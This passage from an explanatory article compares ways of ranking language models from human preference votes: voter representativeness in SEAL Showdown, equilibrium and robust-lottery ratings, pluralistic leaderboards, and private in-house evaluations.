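The voters are much less typical. Of Showdown's users, 88.6% were attending or had attended college, and only 5.1% had no more than a high school education. Yet Gu (2025) promises "representative rankings from a global user base" in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*. Scale knows its users' ages, countries and education, and publishes separate rankings for different groups, but its technical report doesn't describe weighting those groups to match a population.

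The separate rankings do support one of HUMAINE's findings, that Google's Gemini did better with older people. According to Gu, ChatGPT led among users aged 30 to 50, while Gemini tied with ChatGPT and Claude for first among those over 50. The results agree even though the two companies recruited in different ways and used different models.

Showdown is also an example of why the mix of prompts matters. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1,094 without extended thinking (extra reasoning before it replies) and 1,067 with it. On difficult prompts, the Claude models generally did better with extended thinking, but these prompts were too rare to decide the overall ranking, and the ranking penalised slower replies. A research laboratory that mostly asks difficult questions might therefore prefer the lower-ranked version.

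Weighting votes to match a country's population helps a government that wants to know which model its citizens would prefer. It is less useful to most companies, because a census counts people who never use a chatbot and a product's customers rarely resemble the nation. An electricity supplier's chat window, for example, may serve mostly people who have just moved house. Petrova and colleagues' method could use the supplier's customer shares instead of census shares, but only for the characteristics that HUMAINE recorded, which don't include education, income or experience with chatbots.

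Both companies also have a commercial interest in arguing that open voting sites attract the wrong people. Prolific sells access to research participants, and Scale sells data that people create for AI developers. Their findings may still be right, and Prolific has released its dataset so that others can check its work. Scale keeps its votes private and promises not to share similar data with outsiders until it is at least 60 days old. This makes it harder for developers to train for the ranking, but also harder for anyone to verify it.

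### Ratings that resist repeated prompts

Some researchers want to change how a ranking combines votes rather than who casts them. The usual Bradley-Terry rating depends on how often each kind of prompt appears, so someone can lower a model's rating by submitting many prompts that it handles badly. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that even impartially designed leaderboards can be manipulated if they use Bradley-Terry ratings.

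In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) propose treating evaluation as a three-player game. One player picks a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each pick a language model. The king and the rebel each score when their own model gives the better answer. The player who picks the prompt scores when one answer is clearly better, whichever it is. The rebel loses points for picking the same model as the king.

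The method looks for an equilibrium, in which each player chooses among their options with certain probabilities and none could do better by changing strategy alone. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain or lose by switching to that model:

$$\text{rating}(m) = u_{\text{king}}(m,\, x_{\text{others}}) - u_{\text{king}}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the equilibrium and $u_{\text{king}}$ is the king's average score. The best models have a rating of zero, and weaker ones have negative ratings.

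Adding 500 copies of a prompt gives the player who picks prompts no new options, so it should leave the ratings unchanged. But a game can have many equilibria, and copies can affect which one is selected, because the usual method starts by spreading probability evenly over all the options. With one copy of prompt X and nine of prompt Y, Y would start with 90% of the probability. Liu and colleagues instead measure how similar the options are and treat identical ones as a single option, so X and Y each start with half.

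They tested this on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts with 17 models and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 additions, Gemini 1.5 Pro had fallen well down the ordinary ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even after 500. Without any additions, the two rankings were similar, with a few models moving one or two places. Gemini may favour its own answers, so its first place means little. The relevant result is that its equilibrium rank did not change as copies were added.

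The method needs much more data than an arena collects. The judge rated every pair of models eight times on every prompt, which comes to at least 544,000 judgments. The ratings also depend heavily on a few prompts that separate the strongest models.

For a company, ignoring repetition may be a mistake. If half of an electricity supplier's customers ask how to submit a meter reading, the supplier wants that question to count for half the score. An equilibrium rating treats the repeated messages as one option and might give it almost no weight, because every strong model answers it well. The rating describes how a model would do if someone chose the most revealing prompts, while the supplier wants to know how often the model would satisfy its customers.

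### Lotteries and pluralistic rankings

Bradley-Terry ratings also assume that models fall into a single order. Suppose model 1 usually beats model 2, model 2 usually beats model 3, and model 3 usually beats model 1. No set of ratings can describe this cycle, because model 1 would have to be rated both above and below model 3. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider maximal lotteries, an idea from voting theory that can describe it. A maximal lottery assigns each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn with those probabilities wins at least half the time on average against any fixed rival. If each model in the cycle beats the next equally often, each gets a probability of one third.

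Khalaf and colleagues point out that this method can be very sensitive to the mix of voters. In their invented example, English speakers prefer model 1 to both of the others, while among Spanish speakers each model beats one rival and loses to the other. In both groups, the preferred model in each pair wins 80% of the time. If 49% of votes come from English speakers, the lottery gives models 1 and 3 a probability of almost half each. At 51%, model 1 beats both rivals overall, though it beats model 3 only narrowly, and the lottery gives it all the probability.

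Their solution, a robust lottery, maximises the result under the worst mix of voter groups that the evaluator considers plausible. The evaluator chooses $\rho$, the share of the voters' weight that might belong to different groups. When $\rho$ is 0, the method is an ordinary maximal lottery. When $\rho$ is 1, it allows for any mix, including one in which everybody belongs to the least satisfied group.

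They grouped LMArena votes by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery put all the probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust version divided it among Gemini, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-out votes, the robust lottery did better in the language group with the lowest win rate and slightly worse in the group with the highest. A website that can send people to several models might use such a result directly, but a company that has to sign one contract would need a single winner.

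In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) keep the ranking but try to give large minorities a model they like near the top. In their example, 60% of users rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley-Terry puts a, b and c in the top three, the models that the 40% like least.

They propose a rule called local stability. A top list of $k$ models breaks the rule if more than $1/k$ of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the example, the top three models break the rule because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c.

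Ordinary arena votes often can't reveal such a minority. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a second population that produces exactly the same vote shares for every pair of models, even though everyone's favourite is a, b or c. To tell the two populations apart, a site has to ask the same person to compare several models. The proposed method therefore needs more comparisons per person as the top list gets longer, and the site has to choose them as it goes.

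To test the method, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users whose preferences clustered around the actual arena rankings for 20 categories of prompt. When the clusters were tight, the Bradley-Terry ranking violated the rule for the top four and the top five, while both of their new methods satisfied it throughout. When preferences within each cluster varied widely, Bradley-Terry also satisfied it. The simulation shows that the problem can arise with realistic differences between categories, but it doesn't measure how many real users a current leaderboard serves badly. The mathematical guarantee is also weak for short lists, because the share of dissatisfied users it allows is about 16 times what the rule permits, which exceeds 100% for a top five.

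### Average performance or robustness

Suppose model X would satisfy 90% of a service's English-speaking users and 50% of its Spanish-speaking users, and model Y would satisfy 80% of both groups. If 85% of the users speak English, X satisfies 84% overall and Y satisfies 80%. X is therefore better on average across the service's users, but Y is better if the models are judged by how well they serve the worst-off group.

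These are answers to different questions, so neither corrects the other. A company that knows its mix and wants as many good replies as possible should use the average. A public service that has to work for every group, or a company that doesn't know who its users will be, might reasonably choose Y. A robust lottery with a small $\rho$ is a compromise for an evaluator who trusts most of the estimated mix but suspects that, for example, 10% of it is wrong.

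None of these methods can account for groups or prompts that are missing from the data. If no Spanish speakers had voted, the calculation for the worst-off group would have left them out, even if they were the worst off.

### A private test from one's own use

A company that already has customers can avoid most of these corrections by testing the candidate models on a random sample of those customers' messages. It replays the messages to each model and has suitable people judge the replies. The prompts then come from the company's own customers and reflect what they ask about, including subjects that no public site covers.

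The judges matter as much as the prompts. Staff can check whether a reply follows company policy, but they may not know what the customer wanted. The company could instead copy Showdown and occasionally ask customers to choose between two replies mid-conversation. The test would then reflect customers' preferences as well as their questions, though only for those willing to vote, and some customers would see worse replies than usual.

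The main difficulty is collecting enough judgments. In the two-model example, A would win 44% of the company's comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting that B is better, at the usual 95% confidence level, the company needs about 540 judgments. If A would win 48%, the company needs about 4,900. At two minutes per judgment, that is 18 hours of work in the first case and 163 in the second.

A small private test can still be more accurate than the public score, which is 8 points too high for the company. A random sample of 100 of the company's own prompts has a typical error of 5 points, and one of 400 has a typical error of 2.5.

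The company can reduce the work by using public results to choose two or three candidates. It can also combine human verdicts with cheaper ones from an LLM judge. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* describes a method in which people judge some of the prompts and an LLM judge scores all of them. If the LLM judge favours A more on the prompts that people judged than on the full set, the method lowers A's human score accordingly. The saving depends on how well the LLM judge's scores predict the human verdicts. With a correlation of 0.6 and plenty of LLM scores, the company would need about a third fewer human judgments.

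The company can test rare but serious requests separately, as with the health service's questions about drug doses, and weight the results by those requests' share of its traffic. Reweighting is much safer here than with public prompts, because the extra requests come from the same users and the company knows exactly how much more often it selected them.

A private test also has to change as its users do, so the company should draw new messages regularly. It should remove personal details before sending the messages to outside developers, and check that its agreements allow this use. A business with no customers yet can run a small pilot, but the first people to try a new product may differ from those who come later.

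Other organizations can't compare their results with a private score. If one bank reports that a model wins 58% of its comparisons and another reports 52%, the difference may come from their customers, their judges or the rival models they tested. Outsiders also can't check the score for mistakes, and a supplier can't easily dispute a result based on prompts it isn't allowed to see.

The company can make its result easier to interpret by including a few hundred public prompts in the test. Its judges should compare the same models on both sets without knowing which set each prompt came from. If they agree with the public ranking on the public prompts but prefer a different model on the company's prompts, the prompts are the likely reason. If they disagree with the public ranking even on the public prompts, the difference probably comes from the judges or from how the company runs the models.
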